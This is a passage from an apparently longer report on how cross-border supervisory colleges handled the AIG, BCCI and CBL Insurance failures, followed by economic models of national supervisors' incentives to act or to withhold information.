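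These swaps looked very safe because other investors would absorb the first losses on each bundle. AIG would have to pay only after losses had used up every layer below its own, including one rated AAA, the top credit rating. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran Financial Products, told investors it was hard to imagine any reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even one dollar on the swaps. This was defensible as a forecast of defaults, since AIG's first loss from an actual default came in the last quarter of 2008 and amounted to $15 million.

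But AIG ran out of cash long before the bonds defaulted. As the market for mortgage bonds collapsed, falling prices required AIG to post collateral that its model had not accounted for. Goldman Sachs made the first demand, for $1.8 billion, on 27 July 2007. A year later AIG had handed over $16.5 billion, and at the time of the rescue demands were nearly $24 billion, according to Peirce. By the end of September 2008, AIG had posted about $32 billion. Financial Products could no longer fund itself, so the money had to come from the parent.

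### Lending out the insurers' bonds

AIG's life insurers owned large portfolios of bonds. AIG lent some of these bonds to banks and brokers, usually for a month at a time, and received cash as security, normally at least 102 per cent of what the bonds were worth. AIG could invest this cash and keep part of the earnings, but it had to repay the cash when the borrower returned the bonds. A cautious lender invests the cash in assets it can sell quickly, since most borrowers may want their money back within weeks.

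AIG bought long-term mortgage securities. Its internal limit on asset-backed securities, which include these, rose from 50 per cent of the invested cash in 1999 to 75 per cent in December 2005. That month, Financial Products decided to stop selling swaps on bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, because it thought lending standards had deteriorated. Peirce finds that asset-backed securities made up 65 per cent of AIG's programme at the end of 2007, compared with 26 per cent in a sample of other lenders' programmes.

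AIG owed borrowers $76 billion under the American part of the programme at its height in 2007, and 60 per cent of that part's investments were mortgage securities. When the market for these securities weakened, AIG could sell them only at a loss, so it lent out more bonds and used the new cash to repay the borrowers who were leaving. The whole programme grew from $70 billion in August 2007 to $94 billion in October.

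That gave AIG more time, but on worsening terms. By September 2008 some borrowers were giving it cash worth only 73 or 80 per cent of the bonds they borrowed, and AIG's parent company had put in $3.3 billion to cover such gaps and losses on sales. Between 12 and 30 September, borrowers demanded about $24 billion back. At the end of that month, the programme's roughly $40 billion of mortgage securities were worth $23.5 billion.

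AIG's swap and bond-lending businesses made each other's problems worse. Banks that heard about the swap losses stopped renewing their bond loans, and AIG could no longer use the cash it paid them as swap collateral. On 15 September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which led to more demands for collateral. AIG paid its bond borrowers $5.2 billion that day.

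The Federal Reserve made its $85 billion loan the next day, and the government took almost 80 per cent of the company. The government eventually authorised a total of $182.3 billion in aid, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011), though AIG did not draw all of it.

### What the supervisors found, and when

The OTS examined Financial Products in 2005 and reported its findings to AIG's board in March 2006. According to Finn, the OTS found weaknesses in how the unit documented complex transactions, tested its positions against bad markets, managed credit risk and told staff how much risk they could take. These were sensible criticisms of a derivatives business, but the OTS did not order AIG to reduce the swaps, and AIG made no serious effort to do so. Financial Products had stopped taking on new subprime business a few months before the report, with about $80 billion of swaps and commitments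 on its books.

Early in 2007, after another review, the OTS recommended that AIG reconsider the assumptions in its models because the subprime market was getting worse. In June it took formal enforcement action, but against the savings bank, over how an affiliate made mortgage loans in the bank's name. AIG had to set aside $128 million, mainly to help the affected borrowers.

In July 2007 the OTS took a limited look at the swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the OTS concluded the risk was too small to measure and postponed a detailed review until the following year, citing a shortage of time and staff. Goldman Sachs made its first demand for collateral a week later.

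The college met in November 2007. Texas insurance officials had recently discovered how AIG was investing the cash from its bond loans. They told the other supervisors about this and said the programme had already lost $1 billion on paper. They also spoke privately with the OTS, which never followed up with them, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel.

Texas regulators found something that affected the whole group and told the right people ten months before the rescue. A college can hardly be expected to do more to get information to its lead supervisor. The OTS had just spent the year reviewing another AIG business exposed to the same mortgage market. Combining the information on both businesses would have shown swaps on about $78 billion of debt and roughly $46 billion of mortgage securities in the American lending programme. Not all of the $124 billion was subprime, but much of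 it depended on American house prices, and both businesses might need cash from the same parent.

In February 2008, AIG announced large losses on the swaps, and its auditor found a serious weakness in the way AIG valued them. Lee (2008), the OTS official in charge of conglomerates, responded in March with a letter to the board. Lee complained that Financial Products had been able to keep AIG's own risk managers at a distance while doubts about the valuations mounted, and noted that two AIG businesses had cut their subprime exposure while two others had increased theirs.

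The OTS lowered its ratings of the group overall and of its risk management, both from 2 to 3. A 3 for risk management meant "moderate deficiencies". Lee gave AIG 30 days to submit a plan for correcting them and asked for monthly progress reports. The OTS began reviewing AIG's plan in August. It started its detailed review of the swaps in September, ten days before AIG went to the Federal Reserve for help, and finished it in October, after the government had taken control of the company.

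The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had no supervisory role at AIG, had meanwhile grown worried. On 11 August two of its staff met the OTS's AIG team. Coffey (2008) calls this a "long sought meeting" in *AIG*, a note for colleagues at the New York Fed. AIG had raised $20 billion in May, mainly to have cash to meet its obligations as they came due. It had already put $6 billion to $7 billion of that into Financial Products and had $12 billion to $13 billion left. The OTS team was "generally comfortable" with this and confident that AIG could raise more if it had to, but had not yet read the latest statements on AIG from the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's. When the New York Fed staff mentioned that Standard & Poor's wanted stable earnings in the third quarter, the OTS team pointed out several times that this left AIG only 45 days.

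The OTS team also thought borrowers would keep renewing their loans because the bonds AIG lent were scarce. But Coffey cautioned that, according to a team covering one of the borrowers, that bank did not need the bonds and AIG was using the loans to raise cash. If that was typical, borrowers had little reason to renew once they doubted AIG.

Within days, Coffey reached a different conclusion from the OTS. In an analysis quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Coffey wrote that AIG was "under increasing capital and liquidity pressure" and seemed to need substantial long-term funds. Coffey's concerns included losses in the lending programme, the collateral that AIG would owe after a downgrade, and its small reserve of credit lines. In early September a colleague at the New York Fed called AIG's liquidity position "precarious".

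The New York Fed probably had the better view because it dealt with the banks on the other side of AIG's contracts and had watched similar problems develop at banks over the previous year. The OTS had the legal supervisory role, but much of what it knew came from AIG and its other supervisors.

### A weak supervisor, chosen by AIG?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had engaged in regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business to fall under lighter rules. According to the commission, AIG built a large business in an unregulated product, located much of it in London and selected "a weak federal regulator", the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The commission also found that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise a group of AIG's size and complexity.

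The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a weak supervisor. John Reich, its former director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its swaps. He said that an agency like the OTS supervising all of AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant", and that the belief that it could grow into the job had been "pie in the sky dreaming". The OTS had nevertheless campaigned in Europe for the role.

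It is less certain whether AIG chose the OTS because it was weak. AIG came under OTS supervision by choosing to own a savings bank, but the Congressional Oversight Panel describes the motive only as something that "some have speculated". Financial Products dated from 1987, 13 years before the savings bank opened, and sold its first swap on a mixed CDO in 2004, four years after. Without the bank, AIG would have had less federal supervision, since no other federal agency was responsible for its parent company. OTS supervision became more valuable to AIG after 2005, when it could satisfy the new European directive.

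The group's structure could therefore determine who led its supervision, whatever AIG intended. If a company can change its lead supervisor by buying or setting up a small subsidiary, that supervisor has a reason to be lenient, because a strict supervisor may lose the role.

### Did the OTS lack the power to act?

The OTS gave a different explanation. Finn told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the law on savings bank owners existed to protect savings banks and their depositors, and that the OTS never had authority to protect the financial system as a whole. Credit default swaps were unregulated. The French decision on equivalence had given the OTS no new powers, and it had to work through the insurance supervisors before asking an insurer for information.

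This argument is partly persuasive. The OTS could restrict an activity of the parent company if it had reasonable cause to believe that the activity seriously threatened the savings bank. Financial Products did no business with the bank, so AIG could have argued that no such threat existed. No law required a minimum amount of capital for swaps, either. Congress had largely exempted them from securities and futures regulation in 2000, and state insurance supervisors could not treat them as insurance.

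But the OTS's own conduct weakens its argument. It examined Financial Products, criticised its controls and demanded a plan from AIG. Apart from the French interest in Banque AIG, Financial Products had no other supervisor, so the duty to defer to one could not have stopped the OTS there. Scott Polakoff, the OTS's acting director after the rescue, said it should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps and start reducing them before December 2005, which suggests it had the power to do so. Staff also told the Congressional Oversight Panel that, as far as they knew, the OTS had never used the procedure for looking more closely at a subsidiary that another authority supervised.

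A supervisor with doubtful powers can still write to the board, refuse a good rating or warn the college. The OTS eventually did the first two in March 2008. AIG could have ignored the same steps in 2006, when the OTS reported on its examination, but there is no sign that the OTS tested the limits of its powers. Its defence is stronger on the lending programme, because state supervisors had direct authority there.

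### The states and the lending programme

Peirce, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that most accounts of AIG focus on Financial Products and overlook the company's bond-lending programme. State insurance supervisors had full authority over the life insurers that owned the lent bonds, so heavily regulated companies had taken large risks under supervision. Peirce concludes that AIG needed better risk management rather than another regulator, and that the government should have left the company to face the consequences in the market.

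Eric Dinallo, then head of New York's insurance department, disputed that the lending programme was the main cause of the bailout. He testified to the Senate that there would have been no bailout without Financial Products (Senate Banking Committee, *American International Group*, 2009). The life insurers lost about $17 billion on the mortgage securities, less than 5 per cent of their $400 billion in assets, and New York calculated that they would have remained solvent by about $10 billion without federal help. New York also examined 25 lending programmes and found this kind of trouble only at AIG.

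Dinallo's comparison with total assets understates the risk. Insurers owe most of their assets to policyholders, and a surplus of $10 billion is only 2.5 per cent of $400 billion, in a year when prices were still falling. The comparison also ignores speed, because even a solvent insurer may be unable to raise $24 billion in under three weeks. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted that New York's view assumed the parent had money to spare, although Financial Products needed that money too.

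Dinallo has the better case on the cause of the run. Borrowers pulled out when they heard about the swaps, and the panel thought the swaps alone would probably have brought AIG down. The lending programme made AIG's shortfall much larger and a private rescue harder.

Sources disagree about how well the states supervised the programme. New York and other states said they began asking questions in 2006 and had AIG reduce the programme from 2007. AIG's chief risk officer did not remember this, and Peirce reports that there is no written record. New York told the panel it had noticed the mortgage securities in mid-2006 but raised no objection because they had AAA ratings. Dinallo conceded to the Senate that monitoring before 2007 had fallen short. He blamed this partly on AIG's pooling of bonds from insurers in several states into one programme, which made several supervisors "all somewhat responsible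 for it".

The states did better once Texas had found the problem. They required monthly reports and obtained a guarantee from AIG's parent, which reached $5 billion in June 2008. They wanted to shrink the American lending programme gradually so that the insurers would not have to sell investments at a loss, and by that September it had fallen from $76 billion to $58 billion. This was reasonable if borrowers stayed calm, but it was a poor plan for AIG because the group's other large problem was about to frighten them. The OTS was the supervisor best placed to warn the states of that.

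Authority over each insurer was not enough when the programme belonged to all of them and its fate depended on Financial Products. Peirce's evidence therefore supports having a competent supervisor of the whole group at least as much as it supports relying on the market.

### Would a stronger supervisor have seen it?

The Congressional Oversight Panel thought it unlikely that the OTS, or even a more coherent system of regulation, could have prevented the buildup of risks that AIG's own managers had failed to understand. But it added that the OTS had both "the power and the duty" to spot these risks and make AIG reduce them.

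AIG's executives had not known that falling bond prices could trigger demands for collateral. The rating agencies and the outside auditor accepted the assumptions in AIG's model. The Federal Reserve, a larger and more expert supervisor than AIG's, did not prevent the same mistake at Citigroup, which reported paper losses of about $18 billion on similar investments in 2007.

A supervisor could have been useful without predicting the crash. By early 2006, one part of AIG had decided that subprime lending had become too risky, while another part was buying more subprime debt. A supervisor who knew both facts could have asked the board to explain. AIG's auditor raised the contradiction in November 2007, and the OTS raised it in March 2008.

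Financial Products had sold nearly all of its dangerous swaps by the end of 2005, and getting rid of them would have meant paying someone else to take them. But AIG only started buying large amounts of mortgage securities with cash from its securities lending in late 2005. A supervisor who saw the whole group in 2006 might therefore have prevented much of that buying, even if it was too late to prevent the swap sales.

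### What American law changed

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which abolished the OTS and moved its responsibility for the owners of savings banks to the Federal Reserve. The act also brought most swaps under federal regulation. It required central clearing for many standard contracts and set collateral rules for others, so a company could no longer sell such protection on AIG's scale without setting anything aside. It also created a Federal Insurance Office, which studies the industry but does not supervise insurers.

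According to GAO, the act let the Federal Reserve supervise a group like AIG if the group owned a savings bank, as AIG had, or if the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a new body of regulators, designated it as a possible threat to the country's financial stability.

AIG told GAO in 2011 that it had had no consolidated supervisor since the OTS gave up the role. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG in July 2013, which put it under the Federal Reserve, and removed the designation in September 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. By then AIG was much smaller and had repaid the Federal Reserve's loans, and the government no longer owned shares in it. State insurance supervisors again took the lead.

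Finn had recommended a more permanent arrangement, in which a federal supervisor specialising in insurance would oversee any group consisting mainly of insurers, with full power over the subsidiaries that had no supervisor of their own. That supervisor could have set capital requirements for Financial Products or restricted its business without having to show that it endangered a savings bank. Congress did not create such a supervisor. A large American insurance group today has federal group supervision only if it owns a certain kind of bank or the council decides that it is dangerous enough.

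### AIG under today's college rules

AIG as it was in 2007 would easily qualify as an IAIG, since almost half of its revenue came from outside the United States. It would therefore need both a college and a crisis management group.

The current rules would have made the most difference after Texas spoke in November 2007. The college would have had a list of actions with a member responsible for each, so someone would have had to report back on the lending programme. The lead supervisor's assessment of the whole group would also have given members a reason to examine the swaps and the mortgage securities together, and to ask what the parent had guaranteed.

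The rules would have had less effect on the choice of the OTS as lead supervisor. Direct powers over the parent company count in that choice, and the OTS had them in 2007, although a savings bank agency looks unsuitable on skills and resources. New York, Texas and the other states could look at the parent only so far as it affected their insurers. The supervisors might have chosen the OTS again, or a state that understood insurance but couldn't give orders to Financial Products. International standards cannot provide a good lead supervisor if the home country has not created one.

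A complete list of the group's companies would not have helped much either. The OTS knew that Financial Products existed and had examined it, but misjudged the risk.

A common capital standard might have exposed that misjudgement. According to Coffey, the OTS's own system attributed only about $2 billion of capital to Financial Products, which had a balance sheet of about $100 billion. But the ICS might have missed the danger too, because before 2007 few people expected AAA mortgage securities to fall far. A capital ratio is also a poor guide to how quickly a company may need cash. AIG would have needed a separate test of what it would owe within a few weeks if its rating fell and its bond borrowers ended their loans at the same time.

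The crisis management group would have required earlier preparation, and a meeting about AIG's liquidity should not have had to wait until August 2008. But the New York Fed was neither AIG's supervisor nor its resolution authority, and central banks are still often outside such groups. AIG's parent had no resolution authority in 2008. Dodd-Frank has since created a procedure for the government to wind up a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the financial system.

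The French would still have faced a difficult choice. In a periodic check of the kind ICP 25 now recommends, the Commission Bancaire could have asked in the autumn of 2007 what the OTS had done about the swaps since January. If the answer had worried it, it could have withdrawn its recognition or acted through Banque AIG, the French bank. By August 2008 Coffey had heard that it was possibly pressing the bank to reduce its exposure to Financial Products. That could protect the bank, but no college rule, then or now, would have let the French order Financial Products to reduce its swaps.

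## Two other failures: BCCI and CBL Insurance

At AIG, the lead supervisor heard an important warning from a member of its college and did not follow it up. Colleges can also fail because nobody is in a position to lead, or because supervisors withhold information from each other. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which collapsed in 1991, had all three problems, though not all at once. CBL Insurance, a New Zealand company that failed in 2018, had a home supervisor with clear authority over it, but almost everyone who stood to lose money lived in other countries.

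### A bank that no country supervised whole

BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg. It owned two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, according to the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's *Bank of Credit and Commerce Hong Kong Ltd (BCCHK)* (1991). But BCCI managed most of its worldwide business from London.

*The Regulators*, a chapter of the US Senate report on BCCI by John Kerry and Hank Brown, explains how this left the group without an effective supervisor. Luxembourg did not supervise BCCI as a whole because it did no banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks it licensed. The Bank of England, which supervised banks in Britain at the time, considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two. BCCI also had separate auditors for its Luxembourg and Cayman halves.

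Under the Concordat, the home supervisor was responsible for the whole group, so Luxembourg was formally responsible for BCCI. Under the tests insurance supervisors now use, the Bank of England would have had a good claim to lead its supervision, since BCCI's managers worked in London.

A host supervisor could still protect its own market. In the 1970s John Heimann, then New York State's chief bank supervisor, blocked a BCCI-backed attempt to buy a New York bank. He had found that BCCI had no central regulator and no consolidated accounts, so nobody could determine its true condition. BCCI then entered the United States secretly, through investors who posed as the real buyers. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the purchase of a bank later renamed First American, after the investors and their lawyers falsely assured it that BCCI was not behind the deal.

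### The college and the rescue plan

BCCI's college first met in May 1988, with supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain. They had wanted for some time to monitor the whole group. This became easier in late 1987, when Price Waterhouse became its only auditor, according to a minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament (*HC Deb 23 July 1991 vol 195 cc464-5W*, 1991). The Cayman Islands was not a founding member, although one of BCCI's two main banks was incorporated there. Hong Kong joined in July 1989.

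In early 1990, BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, told the Bank of England about large loan losses and evidence of fraud at BCCI. *The Regulators* reports that in April the Bank of England reached an agreement with BCCI, Price Waterhouse and the government of Abu Dhabi, which had recently become the majority shareholder. Abu Dhabi would cover the losses, and Price Waterhouse would certify the accounts for another year. The Bank of England also let BCCI move its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, where British and American investigators later could not get at them.

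There was a case for a rescue, because BCCI had about a million depositors and Abu Dhabi had the money to protect them. But people who deposited money after April 1990 did not know what the Bank of England knew.

From June 1990 the college discussed splitting BCCI into three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. The Senate report condemns the plan as a return to the structure that had let BCCI escape supervision. This criticism is only partly fair, because each new bank would have had a supervisor where it did business. But someone would still have had to watch the dealings between the three banks, and nobody yet knew how much fraud they would inherit.

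It is unclear how much the other college members learned in 1990. A member of Parliament later asked the government to publish a report that the college had commissioned from Price Waterhouse in September 1990. The Chancellor refused, saying that banking secrecy law covered any such reports, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1991 vol 195 c598W* (1991). Hong Kong's banking office learned of the suspected fraud only at a college meeting in London on 2 July 1991, according to the Hong Kong Financial Secretary's *Suspension of operations of the Bank of Credit and Commerce Hong Kong* (1991). The office had sent a representative at short notice without knowing the meeting's purpose.

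The Bank of England also withheld information from the Federal Reserve, because it feared a run on BCCI and wanted to protect the rescue. In the spring of 1990 the Federal Reserve asked for details of BCCI's large loans to the investors who had bought First American. The investors had put up their shares as security, and this was evidence that BCCI was the real owner. *The Regulators* estimates that withholding the details delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. American agencies had also failed to share information with one another. The CIA reported to the Treasury in 1985 and 1986 that BCCI owned First American, but the Treasury did not pass the reports on to the Federal Reserve.

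The rescue plan ended in late June 1991. Price Waterhouse reported that it could not tell how far the fraud extended, and the Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, was preparing criminal charges that would have brought the bank down anyway. Supervisors closed BCCI on 5 July. Kerry and Brown credit the closure to Morgenthau rather than the supervisors, and suggest that without the criminal investigation the Bank of England might have gone ahead with the plan.

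Hong Kong had prepared better than most. Its banking commissioner had pressed the local BCCI bank to lend less to the rest of the group, and this lending fell by more than 99 per cent between the end of 1989 and June 1991. This is a form of ring-fencing, which means keeping a subsidiary's assets in its own country so that the rest of the group cannot use them. The commissioner judged the local bank sound and at first decided to let it open after BCCI was closed elsewhere. The bank still suspended operations within days, and provisional liquidators took over on 17 July. A host supervisor can keep a subsidiary's money in the country but may not be able to save a bank that shares the name of a failed one.

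### What the Bingham inquiry found

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how the authorities had supervised BCCI. Bingham blamed the fraud on the criminals who had committed it, according to the government's summary in Hansard's *HL Deb 22 October 1992 vol 539 cc859-74* (1992). But he also found that the Bank of England had been slow to supervise BCCI properly and had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead. Communication between supervisors, auditors and shareholders had not been good enough.

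Bingham also found that the Bank of England had misjudged its powers. It had received wrong legal advice about whether it could withdraw BCCI's licence after a money-laundering case in Florida, and had generally "considerably exaggerated the conditions to be met before it can act", as quoted in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI*. AIG's supervisors had also pointed to limits on their powers that they had hardly tested.

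The lack of a capable lead supervisor probably explains most of what went wrong before the college began. By 1990, however, the Bank of England was leading in practice, since it had negotiated the rescue and had evidence of fraud from the auditor. Its main failures then were not acting firmly on this evidence and not sharing it with a foreign supervisor who asked. Formally designating a better lead would not have fixed either failure.

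### The 1992 minimum standards

In July 1992 the Basel Committee turned parts of the Concordat into four minimum standards. Every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision. A bank should need the consent of both the host and the home supervisor to open an establishment abroad. Home supervisors should have the right to collect information from a bank's foreign establishments. If a bank does not meet these standards, a host supervisor can restrict it or keep it out, as the Concordat already allowed.

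This put pressure on weak home supervisors, because their banks could lose access to foreign markets. But a host first had to judge other countries' supervisors. A Hong Kong paper, *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, suggested checking whether the home supervisor had the legal power to supervise a bank worldwide, exchange information with hosts and stop the bank from setting up in particular places.

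The standards were designed to address BCCI's structure, but they did much less to address the failures of 1990, since supervisors with a right to collect information may still fail to act on it or share it. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), concluded that the standards did not significantly improve international regulation and left gaps through which banks could still avoid it. Countries also had trouble implementing them, and the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) made 29 recommendations for removing the obstacles. GAO pointed out in *International Banking* that coordination between national supervisors was still purely voluntary.

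### An insurer with 1 per cent of its business at home

CBL Insurance belonged to a New Zealand group but earned about 1 per cent of its revenue from insurance in New Zealand, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *About CBL Insurance Limited*. The Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, was CBL's home supervisor. After CBL failed, the Reserve Bank commissioned a review by John Trowbridge, a former Australian insurance supervisor, and Mary Scholtens, a lawyer. *An Independent Review for the RBNZ of the Supervision of CBL Insurance* (Trowbridge and Scholtens, 2019) gives a detailed account drawn from the Reserve Bank's files and staff.

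CBL mainly sold reinsurance, which is insurance for other insurers. Much of it covered French construction, where claims can arrive ten years or more after the customer buys the policy. An insurer in Gibraltar, Denmark or Ireland issued the policy and passed most of the risk, often 80 per cent, to CBL. As a reinsurer, CBL needed no French licence and had no French supervisor.

An insurer of this kind has to estimate future claims and set money aside for them, and CBL set aside far too little. At the end of 2016 it had reserves of NZ$100 million for its French business. Milliman, an actuarial firm, later estimated that it had needed NZ$356 million. CBL assumed that claims would take 25 of every 100 dollars in premiums, while Milliman estimated 70. Expenses took another 30 to 40 dollars. CBL therefore appeared to make a large profit on each policy, when by Milliman's estimate it could at best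 break even, and growing faster made its true position worse.

The Reserve Bank had suspected this for years. Its consultants raised the possibility in 2013, and in August 2014 its own actuary concluded that CBL did not have the capital the rules required. CBL disagreed. The Reserve Bank's lawyers advised that it had to accept the opinion of the actuary CBL had appointed. Trowbridge and Scholtens doubt that this advice was correct. The supervisors were also a small team with about 100 insurers to license and huge claims from the Canterbury earthquakes to worry about.

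CBL's failure would do little harm in New Zealand. In 2015, when its parent wanted to sell shares to the public, the Reserve Bank still had 21 open questions about CBL's solvency. An internal memo on how to respond noted that the vast majority of CBL's policyholders were not New Zealanders. The Reserve Bank settled for more capital and a warning to investors, and the share sale raised $125 million.

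Trowbridge and Scholtens accept that the Reserve Bank could reasonably give CBL less than its full attention, but say that by licensing CBL it had arguably taken on responsibility for the whole business. The second point matters more for a college, because CBL's European customers had no other supervisor who could control the company. A country that benefits from a company's foreign sales may have little reason to pay to protect its foreign customers.

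### Gibraltar asks about CBL

In October 2016, Gibraltar's financial regulator asked the Reserve Bank whether CBL was sound, because it was worried about Elite, a local insurer that had passed about 80 per cent of its business to CBL. The Reserve Bank agreed that the reserves were the biggest risk but indicated no major concerns. Gibraltar offered information about the French market and its rules, but the Reserve Bank did not pursue the matter with Gibraltar.

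Secrecy law allowed the Reserve Bank to give a less guarded answer. Its staff could go to prison for up to three months for an unlawful disclosure, but they could lawfully share information with someone who had a proper interest in it and would keep it confidential. Both authorities could also have used the protections available through the IAIS. Trowbridge and Scholtens conclude that the Reserve Bank should have been more open, although they recognise that it had reason to be careful with a supervisor it hardly knew.

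In June 2017 Gibraltar's supervisor contacted the Reserve Bank again, with a draft report in which the accounting firm PwC found that Elite's reserves were much too low. The Danish and Irish supervisors were also worried about CBL, and EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, became involved. This time the Reserve Bank acted within weeks. In July it raised CBL's required solvency ratio from 100 to 170 per cent and restricted its transactions, and in August it appointed investigators.

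The Central Bank of Ireland supervised CBL Insurance Europe, a sister company that also passed most of its French business to CBL. The bank required CBL to post collateral for its obligations to the Irish company. This protected the Irish company's policyholders, but the pledged assets were no longer freely available to CBL's other customers.

The Reserve Bank did not try to stop CBL from selling more insurance, and CBL's premiums grew by 27 per cent in 2017. The law prevented the Reserve Bank from banning renewals, but it might have been able to restrict new contracts. In February 2018 the Reserve Bank discovered that CBL had paid out about NZ$55 million in breach of its orders, and asked a court to appoint interim liquidators. The court put CBL into full liquidation that November.

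### Would a college have saved CBL?

CBL appears to have had no supervisory college. Trowbridge and Scholtens describe calls and exchanges between the Reserve Bank and European supervisors, but no standing group. International standards would not have required a college. CBL's premiums were NZ$313 million in 2017, far below ComFrame's US$10 billion threshold.

A college might have brought in the French supervisor as early as 2014, which could have explained how claims develop over ten years and how other insurers in the market were doing. Gibraltar would not have had to contact a supervisor it didn't know, and might not have lost the eight months between its two enquiries. But the Reserve Bank could still have given the college the same reassuring answer it gave Gibraltar.

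More information would not necessarily have led the Reserve Bank to act, either. It already had French industry figures from its consultants and a warning from its own actuary. Withholding information delayed action to protect CBL's customers by some months, but the Reserve Bank's reluctance to act on its own doubts delayed it by about three years. Foreign supervisors could have helped most by making it harder for the Reserve Bank to treat CBL as a low priority.

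The Reserve Bank also had no power to supervise the whole group. CBL's parent borrowed money and put it into CBL as capital, so CBL looked stronger while the group as a whole had only taken on more debt. The Reserve Bank could demand information from the parent, but only New Zealand's parliament, not a college, could have given it the power to supervise the parent's capital.

### What failures leave out

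AIG, BCCI and CBL are well documented because they failed. When supervisors persuade a group to reduce a risk, there is usually no inquiry, and confidentiality rules often keep the episode from becoming public. Hong Kong got its local BCCI bank to lend less to the group, but this became public only because the group collapsed.

Looking only at failures can badly distort a judgement about colleges. Suppose that 20 groups with colleges and 20 without them get into serious trouble, and that three of the groups with colleges (15 per cent) and ten of the others (50 per cent) fail. Someone who read only the inquiries into the three failed groups with colleges might find withheld information and ignored warnings in every one, and conclude that colleges are useless.

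Even including the groups that survived would not show whether colleges help, because supervisors may form colleges for the groups that worry them most. BCCI's college began partly because its supervisors already had trouble seeing the whole bank. Groups with colleges could therefore fail more often than others even if the colleges helped.

These cases are better evidence of how supervision can break down than of how often it does. BCCI and AIG show that a college can meet without preventing a collapse. CBL shows that a home supervisor can neglect a danger that falls mainly on foreigners, but not that a college would have changed the outcome.

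Inquiries are also written with hindsight. Trowbridge and Scholtens advise supervisors to act on early doubts instead of waiting for certainty, which would clearly have been right for CBL. But the Reserve Bank supervised about 100 insurers, and its staff probably had doubts about others that proved unfounded. Acting forcefully on all of those doubts would have had drawbacks too, and a review of one failed company cannot measure them.

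## What models, statistics and peer reviews show about cooperation between supervisors

Economists have looked beyond individual failures such as CBL by modelling the incentives of national supervisors and by comparing large numbers of international banks. Supervisors have also reviewed how well their own colleges work.

### When most of the losses fall abroad

Suppose country A's supervisor leads the college of an insurance group and thinks the group has a 20 per cent chance of failing. A failure would cost policyholders and others 500 million, with 30 per cent of the loss falling in A and the rest abroad. The supervisor could remove the danger now by making the group give up its riskiest business. That would cost 40 million in lost profits and jobs, all of it in A. Amounts in the table are in millions.

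| | Counting only country A | Counting all countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting now | 40 | 40 |
| Loss if the group fails | 150 | 500 |
| Expected loss from waiting (20%) | 30 | 100 |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Act |
| Chance of failure above which acting pays | 27% | 8% |

If the supervisor counts only country A's losses, it will wait to act until the chance of failure passes 27 per cent, although the countries together would gain from action at any chance above 8 per cent. If it counted foreign losses at half their value, it would still wait until about 12 per cent.

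A's supervisor delays because A bears only 30 per cent of the losses from a failure but a larger share of the cost of acting. If A also bore only 30 per cent of that cost, perhaps because most of the shareholders lived abroad, its supervisor would compare 12 million with 30 million and act. Its threshold would then be 8 per cent, the same as for all countries together. If A bore 30 per cent of the cost but all the losses, its supervisor would act at 2.4 per cent, which is too early for the countries as a whole.

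*Supervising Cross-Border Banks* (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, 2014) reaches the same conclusion with a model of a bank that has invested 1 unit of money. With probability λ the investment succeeds and returns R, which is more than 1. Otherwise it returns nothing, and the bank's failure costs the wider economy a further c. The supervisor learns λ in advance and can close the bank at once, which recovers the 1 unit. Keeping the bank open is worth λR − (1 − λ)c on average. A supervisor who counts everyone's gains and losses should therefore close it when λ is below (1 + c)/(R + c).

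Beck and colleagues give an example in which the return if the bank succeeds (R) is 1.085, the cost of failure (c) is 0.5, and depositors provide 90 per cent of the bank's funds. If the bank is domestic, its supervisor should step in when the chance of failure exceeds 5.4 per cent. If the bank is international, a supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses will use a different threshold.

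| Bank | Chance of failure at which the home supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Purely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half the deposits are foreign | 7.5% |
| Half the assets are foreign | 6.4% |
| Half the shares are foreign-owned | 2.8% |

A home supervisor is slower to intervene in a weak bank that has foreign deposits and assets, because part of the damage from a failure would fall outside the country. It is quicker to intervene when the bank has foreign shareholders, because most of the profit from a recovery would go abroad. These effects cancel out if the same proportion of the bank's deposits, assets and shares is foreign, however large that proportion is.

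The model also predicts that host supervisors will often be too strict. A foreign-owned subsidiary's depositors and borrowers are usually local, but its owner is abroad, so its host supervisor has little to gain from giving it more time.

These predictions depend on who benefits from waiting. Beck and colleagues point out that the predictions could reverse if closing a bank early were itself expensive and depositors or borrowers bore most of the cost.

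### Why a supervisor might keep bad news to itself

The other members of a college depend heavily on what the home supervisor tells them. In *Cooperation in international banking supervision*, Holthausen and Rønde model this communication as "cheap talk", in which sending a message does not itself make the sender worse off and the recipient cannot verify the message.

If A's supervisor tells the hosts that the group has a 20 per cent chance of failing, the hosts may stop their local companies from sending money to the parent. That could cause the failure or force the expensive action that A wants to put off, so A's supervisor has a reason to report 5 per cent instead. But the hosts know this, so they cannot tell from a report of 5 per cent whether the group is sound. They will leave some failing groups alone if they believe such reports, and restrict some healthy ones if they don't.

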